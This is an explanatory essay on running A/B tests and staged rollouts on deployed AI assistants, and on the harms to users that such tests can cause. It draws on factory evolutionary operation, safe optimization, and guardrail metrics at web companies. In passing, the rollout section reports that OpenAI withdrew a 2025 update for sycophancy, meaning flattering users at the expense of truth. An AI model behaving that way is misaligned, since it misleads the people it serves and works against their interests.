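# Running behavioral experiments on deployed AI systems without harming users

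## What a live experiment on an AI system is, and how it can hurt people

A live experiment is a deliberate change to a system in real use, made to learn its effect. Companies that run AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often change them by retraining the model, rewording its instructions or altering how long it reasons before it answers. Laboratory tests can only partly show whether a change has improved the assistant, so developers also watch what happens when people use the changed version. The best-known kind of live experiment is the A/B test, in which a company randomly assigns users to the current version or a changed one and compares the outcomes.

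Web companies made the A/B test routine. Kohavi, Tang and Xu report in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* that firms such as Amazon, Google and Netflix run thousands to tens of thousands of experiments a year. Companies test on users largely because their own staff are bad at predicting which changes will work. In the book's opening example, Microsoft's search engine, Bing, tested longer headlines on advertisements in 2012. The idea had sat in a backlog for more than six months because nobody thought it was promising. It raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone.

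### What a developer can change

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and retraining changes them. Developers can steer retraining with reward signals, which are scores that make some responses more likely and others less likely. They can add a new signal or give an existing one more influence.

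Other changes don't alter the model's weights. Every conversation starts with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes how, on April 16, 2026, the company added an instruction to the system prompt of its coding assistant, Claude Code, that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of evaluations later showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20. In March, it had lowered the default reasoning effort, the amount of thinking the model does before it answers, from high to medium to cut delays. Users could switch back, but most stayed on the default. After users complained, the company reversed the change in April.

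Developers can also change how a system uses memory. In May 2026, OpenAI improved how ChatGPT draws on past chats, files and connected email for subscribers to two of its paid plans, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Developers can also change routing, the choice of which model answers. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality* (2026) mentions a router that decides when a question can go to the model that answers without reasoning steps. People who reach their usage limit may get a smaller fallback model that does not appear in the menu. Even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone, accuracy or memory can provoke a backlash, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026).

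### From candidate to release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual steps in updating a model. Engineers take a base model and train it on example answers written by people or other models. They then apply reinforcement learning, which scores the model's responses using reward signals and makes high-scoring responses more likely. To make ChatGPT sound warmer, for example, the team might add a signal for warmth. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately and then merges them, so the candidate model may differ from its predecessor in several ways at once.

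Offline evaluation comes next. It tests mathematics, coding, chat and personality on stored or invented prompts, without live users. Staff who specialize in model behavior also talk to the candidate, which OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a release, though in 2025 the blocking tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI gives the candidate to a small number of users only after these steps, in an A/B test that measures thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

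If the results look good, the company releases the candidate to everyone. A careful company uses a staged rollout, releasing the change to a growing share of users and checking it at each step. OpenAI took two days to roll out its April 2025 update, which it soon withdrew for sycophancy, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. The rollback to the previous version took about a day.

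Later accounts add steps before users get the candidate model. After the 2025 episode, OpenAI promised to let behavioral problems block a launch and, in some cases, to run an "alpha" phase with users who opt in. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with the new model in place of the old one, using only chats from people who allow their data to be used to improve models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) treats internal use as a separate stage between research and public release, with alignment tests and close monitoring. Anthropic promised gradual rollouts and "soak periods", which give problems time to surface, for any change that might make its coding assistant less capable.

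### How an A/B test produces an answer

An arm is a group in an experiment together with the version it receives. Users in the control arm keep the current version, and users in the treatment arm get the changed one. Software assigns users to arms at random and keeps each user in the same arm across visits. Randomness matters because users who choose a feature for themselves differ from those who don't. Kohavi and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Office 365, where customers who saw more crashes were less likely to cancel, because heavy users see more crashes and seldom leave.

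Say a developer puts 10,000 people in each arm. Its success metric, the measure the experiment is meant to improve, is the share who return the following week. In the control arm 60% return, in the treatment arm 61.5%. The effect estimate is the difference, 1.5 percentage points. Two groups of this size would differ a little by luck even if the versions were identical, so the analyst works out how much luck could account for. The standard error of the difference is

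√(0.60 × 0.40 / 10,000 + 0.615 × 0.385 / 10,000) ≈ 0.0069,

or about 0.69 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, here from roughly 0.15 to 2.85 points. Over many experiments, intervals built this way contain the true effect about 95% of the time. Zero lies outside this one, so the developer would normally conclude that the change helped, though perhaps by very little.

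Statistical power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. This test has about 58% power to detect a true gain of 1.5 points. Reaching the usual 80% would take around 17,000 people in each arm. Detecting rare harms takes far more people. If the new version doubled the share of users who come to some serious harm in a week, from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, the developer could expect one case in the control arm and two in the treatment arm, too few to tell the versions apart. Detecting that doubling with 80% power takes roughly 235,000 people in each arm. Keeping a test small therefore limits how many users are exposed to a bad version, but it can also leave the harm undetected.

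A plain rollout has no randomly assigned control group. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 to ChatGPT's chat tab in October 2026, paying customers got it a day before those on the Free and Go plans, and comparing those groups would mix up the model's effect with every other difference between them. Anthropic's changes in spring 2026 reached different groups of users on different dates. The company began investigating complaints in early March and at first struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Continuous training on user feedback differs from both an experiment and a rollout, because users' reactions keep changing the model and no fixed version remains to compare.

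### Why a conversation is not a web page

Anyone at Bing could look at the longer headlines and see what the treatment arm was getting. A chatbot experiment is harder to inspect because the output is open-ended. Two people in the same arm may never read the same sentence, and a bad behavior may appear only in response to certain requests. Even OpenAI's replay of past conversations, which drew on about 1.3 million, cannot be expected to measure behaviors rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

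The way people use these systems has changed too. OpenAI admitted in 2025 that advice on deeply personal matters had not been a primary focus, and that it had seen much less of this use a year earlier. By October 2026, users in the United States could connect their bank accounts to ChatGPT, and it could explain a person's own health records. Some subscribers also had access to "dots", agents that use their own computers to keep working on a task between conversations. An agent may have acted on a bad decision before its owner sees it, so the owner can't simply ignore the mistake as they could a bad paragraph.

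Some users also form long relationships with a chatbot. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 101 users of Replika, an AI companion app. On average, they rated their relationship with the companion as closer and more satisfying than their relationship with a close friend, and rated only a close family member higher. The respondents came from Replika forums on Reddit, so the result describes devoted users, who also have the most to lose if the chatbot's personality changes.

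### Four routes to harm

A treatment can hurt the people who receive it. A version that validates a user's doubts or urges an impulsive act does its damage during the test, and rolling it back later does not undo what the user has already done, such as resigning from a job. Even a 1% arm includes a million people if the service has 100 million users.

A misleading result can lead a company to release a bad version to everyone. Some misleading results are due to chance. About 1 in 40 changes that have no effect will look like improvements, with a 95% confidence interval that excludes zero, and a company that runs thousands of tests will adopt a few of them. A badly chosen success metric is worse, because more data will not correct it. Kohavi and colleagues warn that a search engine judged on revenue alone could end up covered in advertisements. For a chatbot, user approval is a tempting metric,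 but OpenAI has acknowledged that user ratings can favor more agreeable answers.

Withdrawing a version can hurt people who have grown attached to it. The best-documented case is the companion app Replika. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika then removed erotic role play for users everywhere, without warning them, and companions that had previously engaged in it now answered "let's change the subject". Kitco's *What happens when your AI chatbot stops loving you back?* (2023) reports that the company claimed 2 million users at the time, 250,000 of them paying.

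De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February of that year. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, but total posting also quadrupled, so shares are a fairer guide than counts. The negative share rose by about 11 percentage points, while it had barely moved over the same weeks of 2022. Posts mentioning mental-health concerns rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of all posts. The researchers read 100 posts on subjects such as depression and found that 34 explicitly mentioned mental-health struggles and 32 blamed those struggles on the changed Replika. Forum posts are not enough to tell how many users suffered or how badly, and the researchers acknowledge that a before-and-after comparison does not establish cause. In March the company let users who had signed up before February return to their old companions.

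To test for a causal effect, the same researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those who imagined that their companion had turned cold scored 51 out of 100 on a measure of mourning. The score was 39 if the company offered a way back to the old version, still well above the 8 for users whose companion had not changed. In a further experiment, even an improvement, a better grasp of language, raised mourning from 14 to 21. These are reactions to imagined events, and Replika's change was a response to a regulator, not an experiment. Both are still relevant to A/B tests, because when a test ends and everyone moves to one version, the users in the other arm lose the version they had.

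Users became similarly attached to GPT-4o, a general-purpose ChatGPT model known for its people-pleasing style. OpenAI removed it in August 2025 and brought it back for paying subscribers after protests, as The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) reports. In a post quoted in Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*, chief executive Sam Altman wrote that suddenly withdrawing models people relied on in their work "was a mistake". He promised "plenty of notice" next time, according to ITPro's *OpenAI admits losing access to GPT-4o will feel frustrating for users*.

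OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when 0.1% of users, or 100,000 of every 100 million, still chose it on a given day. The proportion must have been higher among the subscribers who still had the option. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were building their own substitutes. These reactions show attachment and protest, but they don't measure injury. When OpenAI replaced its default model that May, it let paying users keep the old one for three months.

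Finally, an experiment can affect people who are not in it. An assistant drafts messages that other people receive and gives advice about spouses and employees who never used it. ChatGPT users can name a trusted contact, whom the company may notify if its systems and reviewers detect a serious risk of suicide. A trial of a more or less sensitive detector would change which friends and relatives are notified, though none of them are in the trial. Effects that pass from one user to another also distort the results, since an A/B test assumes that people in the treatment group do not influence those in the control group.

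### Four views of how to proceed

Developers and their critics disagree about how to learn from live use given these risks. Some favor evolutionary operation, the statistician George Box's 1957 method for factories, and would vary the live system in small, planned, repeated steps. Others would randomize every change and protect users with guardrail metrics, which must not worsen by more than a set margin even if the success metric improves. Those who put informed consent first would tell users what the experiment involves and its risks, and include only those who agree. The most cautious would have developers learn as much as they can from stored conversations, simulations and willing testers before a change reaches any ordinary user.

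## The case for small steps: evolutionary operation in factories

In *Evolutionary Operation*, Box (1957) argued that a shortage of technical specialists was holding back the improvement of industrial processes. To address this, he proposed evolutionary operation, or EVOP, in which the people who run a plant also experiment on it during normal production, so that the plant yields information about how to improve the product as well as the product itself. *Methods For Online Sequential Process Improvement* (Rutten, 2015), a doctoral thesis on this family of methods, quotes Box's view that running a plant "to produce product alone" is almost always inefficient.

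In *Quality Improvement*, Box (1991) later extended evolutionary operation to billing, airline baggage and health care. He wrote that all these systems produce information that could improve them, but that most of it had been wasted because managers were too remote to see it and nobody had trained the workers to use it.

Laboratory experiments could not replace this information. The settings that work best in a small vessel are usually only roughly right for a full-scale plant, and a plant's best settings shift as machines wear and raw materials vary. Engineers already had a method for finding better settings, response surface methodology, which Box had helped to found. But it changes the settings so much that some batches can't be sold, which is acceptable in a laboratory but not on a production line. Box therefore kept the changes very small. The effects of small changes are hard to distinguish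 from ordinary variation, but a factory makes the product all day anyway, so it can repeat the comparison many times.

### How a plant runs it

The staff choose two or three settings, called factors, that operators can easily change and that probably affect the result, such as temperature or stirring speed. Bender, Douglass and Kramer, in *Evolutionary Operations*, recommend only one or two. The best settings known so far become the center point. With two factors, four more combinations surround the center like the corners of a square, each a little higher or lower on both factors. All five must lie within limits that the staff already know to be safe, so that every batch should still be fit to sell.

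Operators run the five combinations in turn and record the yield, or whatever else they want to improve. One pass through all five is a cycle. They repeat the cycle with the same settings, and the average for each combination becomes more reliable as they complete more cycles.

They use the averages to work out how much each factor matters. The main effect of temperature is the average result at the two hotter corners minus the average at the two cooler ones. Two factors interact when the effect of one depends on the other, for instance if extra heat helps only in long runs. Comparing the corners with the center shows whether the response is curved. If the center does better than the corners and neither factor has a clear effect, the plant is probably already close to its best settings.

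Box and a colleague published simplified worksheets so that plant staff could do these sums by hand. The results went up on an information board, which Bender and colleagues say hung in a prominent place in the plant so that anyone interested could follow the progress. The first cycle gives no measure of random variation because no combination has run twice yet, so they used an estimate from earlier work.

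A committee of plant staff, managers and a statistician reviewed the figures. *Identifying need for new factors in EVOP* describes teams that met daily or weekly. If an effect was clearly larger than its error limits, the committee could move the center toward the better corner and start a new phase, which is a series of cycles around the new center. If nothing stood out, it could order more cycles, widen the square, try other factors or stop. According to Torczon and Trosset's *From Evolutionary Operation to Parallel Direct Search*, Box left these rules loose on purpose. The name "evolutionary operation" comes from an analogy with natural selection, in which the small changes supply the variation and the plant drops the unfavorable variants.

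### What a small step costs

Suppose a plant runs a reaction at 120 °C for four hours. It varies the temperature by 2 degrees and the time by 10 minutes, and after 16 cycles it has these averages:

| Temperature | Time | Average yield |
|---|---|---|
| 120 °C (center) | 4 h | 80.3% |
| 118 °C | 3 h 50 min | 79.6% |
| 122 °C | 3 h 50 min | 80.3% |
| 118 °C | 4 h 10 min | 79.9% |
| 122 °C | 4 h 10 min | 81.0% |

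The hotter corners average 80.65% and the cooler ones 79.75%, so the main effect of temperature is 0.9 points. The same calculation for time gives 0.5 points. Heat adds 1.1 points in the longer runs and 0.7 in the shorter ones, and the interaction is half the difference between these, or 0.2 points. The four corners average 80.2%, almost the same as the center, so there is no sign of a peak.

As in an A/B test, the committee has to compare the effect with its standard error. Call the standard deviation of a single batch, with the settings unchanged, σ. The average of n batches at one corner has variance σ²/n. An effect is half the sum of two such averages minus half the sum of the other two, so its variance is ¼ × 4 × σ²/n, which is again σ²/n. Its standard error is therefore

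σ / √n.

If σ is 1.8 points, the standard error after 16 cycles is 1.8 / 4, or 0.45. The temperature effect is exactly two standard errors, the usual threshold, while the time effect and the interaction fall short. The committee might now make the hotter, longer corner the new center. The next square would run from 120 to 124 °C and from 4 hours to 4 hours 20 minutes.

Sixteen cycles of five runs make 80 batches. Over such a small range, the effect is roughly proportional to step size, so 1-degree steps would produce an effect of about 0.45 points. Reaching two standard errors would take 64 cycles, or 320 batches. In general, halving the step quadruples the number of cycles. These figures are optimistic because, if the true effect is 0.9 points, the test has only about 50% power after 16 cycles. Reaching the usual 80% takes about 32 cycles.

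The trade magazine Painting & Coating Industry gave an example of a plant whose yield averages 96.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, and whose phases last five cycles. Two standard errors are then 1.4 points. Since the yield cannot rise by more than 3.4 points, the plant could miss a worthwhile improvement unless it ran more cycles.

Smaller steps make each batch safer, but they don't necessarily reduce the total loss from the experiment. If the response is smooth, the better settings largely make up for the worse ones, leaving a shortfall due to curvature. Halving the step cuts this shortfall to about a quarter per batch, but the plant then needs four times as many batches to detect the smaller effect, so the total stays about the same. Small steps mainly protect against a ruined or dangerous batch. A manufacturer can also offset a poor batch with a good one, which is harder to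 justify when the poor result falls on one person and the good one on another.

In practice, plant operators don't need to wait until they are nearly certain. Rutten cites 1968 work by Box and Draper showing that even a few cycles per phase can bring a surprising amount of improvement. When the step is small, a mistaken move does little harm, and the next phase can reverse it.

### The simplex variant

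The number of corners doubles with every added factor, so a design with three factors has 8 corners and one with six has 64. In 1962 Spendley, Hext and Himsworth replaced the square with a simplex, the figure with the fewest corners that can still show which way to move. It has one more corner than there are factors, so for two factors it is a triangle. Torczon and Trosset explain that the three researchers wanted to complete each new design as fast as possible and to have a procedure that could run automatically.

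The plant tries the three corners, then replaces the worst with its reflection through the midpoint of the other two. Suppose the corners are 120 °C for 240 minutes, 122 °C for 240 minutes and 121 °C for 250 minutes, and the first gives the lowest yield. Adding the two better corners and subtracting the worst gives 123 °C for 250 minutes. The plant runs that combination next to complete a new triangle, then repeats the process. Each move after the first triangle requires only one new run and no committee.

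Because the simplex method moves quickly, a single lucky or unlucky batch can send the triangle the wrong way. A common safeguard is to remeasure a corner that has survived several moves, in case its good result was luck. In simulations, Rutten found that the simplex method did better when there was little random variation, while EVOP did better with substantial variation or more than three factors.

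A later version by Nelder and Mead lets the triangle grow and shrink. It became popular for solving numerical problems on computers, where a bad trial wastes only computing time. In a plant, a large expansion could spoil product, and repeated shrinking would make the differences too small to measure. The fixed-size version remained in industrial use. Lynch (2003) recommended it for high-volume production in *EVOP Design of Experiments*, with every change kept inside the plant's existing control limits.

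### Why few factories use it

EVOP did well at first. In *Application of EVOP and Other Optimization Techniques to Processing Plants*, Bacon (1967), of Du Pont of Canada, wrote that a variety of industries had adopted it because it was simple and inexpensive. He added that some attempts in mineral processing had problems, chiefly because the raw material varied too much.

Rutten collects results from later decades. Hunter and Chacko (1971) reported that a chemical plant making polymer latex had raised its throughput by about 25% after varying three factors. Kvist and Thyregod (2005) raised the yield of an industrial enzyme fermentation by 45%. Hulthén and Evertsson (2011) used EVOP to adjust a rock crusher's speed automatically and estimated a gain of 5% to 20% over a fixed speed. These are published successes, so we cannot infer from them how often EVOP achieved nothing.

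Such reports are scarce, though. Rutten searched for publications from 2000 to 2014 and found 107 on EVOP and 37,135 on response surface methodology. Many recent applications are laboratory fermentations, where a spoiled batch matters little, so the main reason for small steps no longer applies.

In a 1974 survey by Hahn and Dershowitz, the most common reason for not using EVOP was reluctance to disturb a manufacturing process that was already working. Other evidence from that year came from chemical plants, where supervisors refused to believe a statistical test if the figures looked the same to them, and would not accept any experiment that might produce substandard goods. They usually insisted on the smallest change they could measure. Experiments with changes that small need an impractical number of cycles, so the supervisors' caution removed the chance of learning anything. Rutten adds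 that engineers turned to models based on the laws of physics in the 1970s, and that some companies may use EVOP without publishing the results.

Cheap sensors and computers have since removed much of the manual work. The statistician Lynn Torbeck, writing for drug manufacturers, asked whether EVOP's time had finally arrived. But when EVOP is automated, written rules must replace the committee's judgment.

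### Algorithms that search within safe limits

Bunin (2015), in *Constraint Back-Offs for Safe, Sufficient Excitation*, added an explicit safety margin to EVOP. Suppose that the impurity in a product must stay below 5%, a limit that works much like a guardrail metric. Bunin calculated how far below 5% the center must lie for every setting within a chosen distance of it to meet the limit too. For two factors the margin is

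b = d × √(κ₁² + κ₂²),

where d is the distance, and κ₁ and κ₂ are the fastest rates at which the impurity can change with each factor. Each factor's full range counts as 1. If the rates are at most 12 and 16 percentage points over the full range and d is 0.05, the margin is 0.05 × 20, or 1 point. The center must then have an impurity of 4% or less.

Bunin's procedure estimates the rates from the latest cycle, increases them as a precaution and adds three standard deviations to each measurement to allow for noise. He tried it on computer simulations of three chemical plants, and it never broke a limit. When he reran one simulation without the margin, the search still got close to the best settings but broke the limit repeatedly. In another plant, the margin and the noise left no room for further steps, so the search stopped well short of the best settings.

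The guarantee holds only if the impurity changes smoothly, the assumed rates are high enough, the staff know how noisy the measurements are, and the first set of trials is already safe. Bunin says that estimating these rates is still a very open problem.

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a form of Bayesian optimization, in which a computer uses the results so far to predict how untried settings would perform. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, list uses that include tuning robots and automated deep brain stimulation. The engineer supplies at least one safe setting and a threshold below which performance must not fall. After every trial the algorithm updates a statistical model that gives each setting x a predicted performance m(x) and an uncertainty s(x). A cautious estimate of performance is then

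m(x) − β s(x),

where β sets the degree of caution. In outline, SafeOpt tries a setting only if it can infer from such cautious estimates that performance will stay above the threshold. Among the settings that qualify, it considers those that might be the best and those that might reveal more safe settings, and it picks the one it is least certain about. The safe region grows outward from the starting point as results come in.

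If the assumptions hold and the engineer accepts a 5% risk of failure, there is at least a 95% chance that no trial in the whole search will use an unsafe setting. The search also approaches the best setting it can reach safely, but it may never find a better one that lies beyond an unsafe region. A setting is "safe" if its underlying performance, without random variation, meets the threshold. If the variation is real and not just measurement error, a single batch from a safe setting can still fall below the threshold.

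SafeOpt requires knowing in advance how steeply performance can change from one setting to the next. The usual proofs also require an upper limit on the RKHS norm, which roughly measures how irregular the performance function is. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, a 2016 paper on tuning robots, points out that, given this limit, the guarantee would hold even if an adversary had chosen the function.

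But engineers seldom know the limit. As far as Fiedler and colleagues could tell, every existing implementation had used rules of thumb instead of the bounds in the proofs, and so had lost the guarantee. They designed a version whose safety does not depend on the norm, though it still needs the limit on steepness. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that nobody can currently ensure the safety of SafeOpt-type algorithms in practice while they rely on a known limit for the norm. It cites experiments in which a wrong limit led to significant violations. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) shows how to estimate the norm from data, deliberately on the high side, and proves safety under its own assumptions.

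### What makes small steps safe

EVOP also depends on a smooth response, so that raising the temperature by 2 degrees changes the product only a little. If a reaction runs out of control at 123 °C, even a small step from 122 to 124 °C is disastrous. The staff must therefore know the dangerous limits beforehand, from laboratory work or long experience, because EVOP cannot discover them safely. They must know the limits along the whole route, since ten successive increases of 2 degrees would take the plant 20 degrees from where it started, even though each committee meeting had approved only a small change.

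Rutten's conditions for EVOP include that the process settles quickly after a change and that results arrive soon. If a coating looks perfect when it leaves the factory but peels a year later, the committee could spend many phases moving toward the settings that cause the peeling.

The standard error of σ/√n also assumes that random variation is independent from one batch to the next. Residue from a previous batch or a change in the weather can break this assumption. In a pet food factory described by Holmes and Mergen, the moisture of the pellets became unstable after 18 hours of EVOP, probably because a large rainstorm raised the humidity. Running the settings close together in time helps, because a slow drift then affects them all in much the same way. Kvist and Thyregod split their enzyme trials into blocks for this reason, so that conditions had to stay stable for only four or five batches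 at a time.

Even with these precautions, a bad batch can occur. A textbook chapter, *Evolutionary Operation*, claims only that there is "(hopefully)" no increase in defective units. As a last protection, factory staff can test a batch, hold it back and scrap it if necessary, so the company bears the loss before the product reaches a customer. A chatbot developer has no time to inspect an answer this way, whether or not small changes to a model have small effects, because the user reads the answer as soon as the model produces it.

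## The case for randomizing every change and guarding it with metrics

Like a chatbot developer who has given a bad answer, a web company cannot take back a bad page once someone has seen it, so it can only limit how many people see it. A factory using EVOP applies a tiny change to everything it makes, whereas a web company applies a change of any size to some of its users and compares them with the rest. Kohavi and colleagues consider this comparison the most reliable way to judge a change wherever a company can do it.

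Their main reason is that people are poor judges of their own ideas. Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year, but a simple change succeeds on the scale of its longer headlines only once every few years. In a 2017 article for Harvard Business Review, Kohavi and Stefan Thomke wrote that only about 10% to 20% of experiments at Google and Bing had positive results. Across Microsoft, roughly a third of tested ideas helped, a third made no difference and a third had negative results.

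Watching what happens after a release is a poor substitute for a randomized test, because holidays, news and competitors' launches also change how people behave. These affect both arms of a randomized test alike, but the assignment must be truly random. Kohavi and colleagues describe an American trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis that failed because doctors influenced which patients received the drug.

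The method needs thousands of largely independent users, a result that shows up during the test, and a product that is easy to change. Kohavi and colleagues give aircraft control software as an exception, because a regulator has to approve changes to it.

### Deciding what counts as better

Before testing anything, a company has to agree on what it wants. Kohavi and colleagues recommend expressing this as an overall evaluation criterion (OEC), a single metric that often combines several measures. The OEC must be measurable during the test, and the company must believe that raising it serves the company's long-term goals. Bing's OEC weighs revenue against measures of user experience such as sessions per user, which falls if people stop using the search engine.

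Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), statisticians at the streaming service Spotify, doubt that one number is enough. In *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, they write that a good overall evaluation criterion (OEC) takes long research and broad agreement within the company, and that staff may struggle to interpret a complicated one. Spotify instead uses a decision rule, specifying in advance which combination of results justifies a release.

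In Spotify's example, a change is supposed to increase the minutes of music people play. Podcast minutes are a guardrail metric, in case the extra music replaces podcast listening, and Spotify also watches the share of users whose app crashes. Spotify recommends releasing a change only if at least one success metric improves significantly, every guardrail passes, no metric gets significantly worse, and the experiment itself passes its quality checks. Without a written rule, different teams could hold themselves to different standards.

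### Checking the experiment itself

*A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017) reports that most teams at Microsoft compute hundreds of metrics for an experiment but use only a handful to decide whether to release the change. Analysts check data quality first, because a bug can make every other number meaningless.

The most useful check is a simple count of the users in each arm. Suppose a test is meant to split 100,000 people evenly but records 50,600 in the control arm and 49,400 in the treatment arm. Although the gap is small, random assignment would produce one that large only about once in 7,000 tests. Statisticians call this a sample ratio mismatch. Perhaps the new version crashes on some phones before it can record the user. The people it served worst would then be missing from the data, and the treatment would look better than it is. Dmitriev and colleagues say that a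 mismatch is usually enough to invalidate the whole experiment.

A similar problem can distort a single metric. Microsoft once changed the MSN home page so that links opened in a new browser tab, and the average time to load the home page appeared to rise by 8.32%. In the control arm, people who followed a link returned with the back button, which reloaded the home page quickly from a stored copy. In the treatment arm, the page was still open in the old tab, so those fast reloads disappeared and the average went up.

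Another test moved a block of links higher on the page. The click-through rate, the share of displays that led to a click, fell by 40% because displays rose by 200% while clicks on the block rose by only 74%. Revenue also rose, and Microsoft judged the change a success. Both results were false alarms, but a shift in who or what gets counted can also hide a real loss.

An A/A test checks the experiment system by giving both arms the same version. At the usual 5% significance level, about one metric in twenty should differ significantly by chance. If many more do, there is a fault in the assignment, the data collection or the statistics, and the company should fix it before trusting an A/B test.

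Alarms can detect problems while a test is running. A few hours into the Bing headline test, one went off because revenue was too high. That usually means a serious bug, such as recording each sale twice, but this time the increase was real. Companies can also set alarms for crashes or errors to stop a test automatically and return everyone in the treatment arm to the control version. The threshold has to be well outside normal variation, or random fluctuations would keep stopping harmless tests. Automatic shutdown therefore catches gross failures quickly but misses subtle ones.

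### What it takes to pass a guardrail

An ordinary significance test starts from the assumption that the change has no effect. A small test will usually find no significant effect, and a hurried team may take that as proof of safety, so collecting less data can make a change look safer.

Spotify uses a non-inferiority test for guardrails, which reverses the burden of proof. The company chooses a margin m, the largest loss it is willing to risk, and assumes that the change has done at least that much damage until the data rule it out. If d is the estimated difference between treatment and control on a metric where higher is better, and SE is its standard error, the change passes only if

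d − 1.96 × SE > −m.

The whole 95% confidence interval for the change's effect on the metric must lie above −m, so a change that lowers the metric by m or more will pass at most 2.5% of the time.

Suppose a guardrail requires the company to rule out a drop of more than 1 percentage point in the share of users who return the following week. If 60% return in both arms, each with 10,000 people, the estimated difference is zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.36 to +1.36 points. An ordinary test would show no significant difference, but the change fails the guardrail because a loss of more than 1 point is still possible. The company needs about 38,000 people in each arm to give a harmless change an 80% chance of passing.

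With more data, a change can pass the guardrail even though it has clearly made things worse. If the interval runs from −0.8 to −0.2 points, it excludes a loss of 1 point, but it also excludes zero. Spotify's rule would block this change, because it also tests every success and guardrail metric for deterioration. Microsoft is more lenient about some guardrails. Almost any new feature makes a page load slightly more slowly, so its teams expect small losses in speed and object only to large ones. But ten releases that each lower a metric by half a point would together lower it by five points.

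Adding guardrails creates a different difficulty. Suppose a company has ten, each with 80% power, meaning that a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing it. If they are independent, the chance that a harmless change passes all ten is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107,

or about 11%. Real metrics tend to move together, which raises the figure, though never above 80%. A company that overlooks this will reject most of its harmless changes, and may be tempted to widen the margins or remove guardrails so that it can release something.

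Schultzberg and colleagues recommend dividing the permitted risk of rejecting a harmless change among the guardrails. If the company accepts a 20% risk, each of the ten guardrails gets 2% and so needs 98% power. A harmless change then has about an 82% chance of passing all ten. In the example above, this takes about 77,000 people in each arm, roughly twice as many as a single guardrail.

The 2.5% limit on passing a harmful change needs no such correction. A change that exceeds one guardrail's margin still has to pass that guardrail's test, however many others there are. Success metrics do need a correction, because an improvement in any one can justify a release. With five independent success metrics, each tested at the 5% level, a change with no effect has a 23% chance of appearing to improve at least one. Spotify therefore divides the 5% by the number of success metrics.

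Choosing the margin is uncomfortable when the harm is rare and serious. Suppose that 1 user in 10,000 normally comes to such harm in a week, and the company wants to rule out a doubling. That margin is 100 more people harmed per million users, and the test needs around 157,000 people in each arm. Ruling out 10 more per million takes a hundred times as many, about 15.7 million in each arm. Even if a company has a metric that can detect the harm, the smallest margin it has enough users to test may be one it would not want to defend in public.

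### Raising the share of users

Companies usually ramp an experiment up to half their users in steps, as in any staged rollout. LinkedIn was running more than 5,000 experiments a year when three of its employees, Xu, Duan and Huang (2018), studied these ramp-ups. In *SQR*, they reported that experimenters had used over 300 different sequences of steps in 2015. The average experiment took four steps of about six days each, and experimenters spent almost as long at 5% of users as at 50%.

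Much of that caution achieved nothing. If a share q of users gets the new version and everyone else keeps the old one, the variance of the estimated effect is proportional to

1 / (q(1 − q)).

The variance is smallest when q is one half. At 5% it is more than five times as large, so a long test at that level exposes people to the change while revealing little about it. Xu and colleagues consider a change that cuts revenue by 1%. Testing it on 10% of users for two weeks costs as much as giving it to everyone for 1.4 days, and at LinkedIn that still doesn't produce enough data to detect the loss. Two days at 50% is enough to detect it, and costs only as much as giving the change to everyone for one day.

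They therefore treat the early steps purely as protection. The company starts with perhaps 1% of users, looks for gross harm and moves on as soon as the risk seems tolerable. It then gives the new version to half its users for at least a week, because a single day would overrepresent heavy users and reactions to a redesign often fade as people get used to it. If engineers worry about server load, they can pause for a day at, say, 75% before the full release.

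Sometimes a company also keeps about 5% of users on the old version for a month or more, to learn whether the effect lasts. Xu and colleagues would do this only to answer a clear question, because most of these long-term holdouts teach nothing. *Online randomized controlled experiments at scale* notes that many medical trials need a much longer follow-up than technology companies usually allow. The holdout may be the only part of the ramp that can reveal a harm that takes months to develop, and by then about 95% of users have the new version.

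To decide how far to ramp, LinkedIn calculates a risk for each metric:

R = |δ| × r × q,

where δ is the relative change in the metric among affected users, r is the share of users the change affects, and q is the share of traffic that would get it. Suppose a feature reaches 10% of users and cuts their activity by 2%. Giving it to half of them carries a risk of 0.1%. If the company tolerates 0.06%, it can go to 25% of users but no further. The formula ignores the sign of δ because apparent improvements sometimes turn out to be bad. LinkedIn also sets minimum values for r and q, since otherwise a terrible experience for very few people would count as almost no risk.

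### Checking results before the end

A company that wants to stop a harmful experiment early has to check the results as they come in. With an ordinary significance test, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. If two versions are identical, a single check at the 5% level produces a false alarm 5% of the time. Five equally spaced checks produce at least one about 14% of the time, and ten checks about 19%. Someone who kept checking forever would eventually get one.

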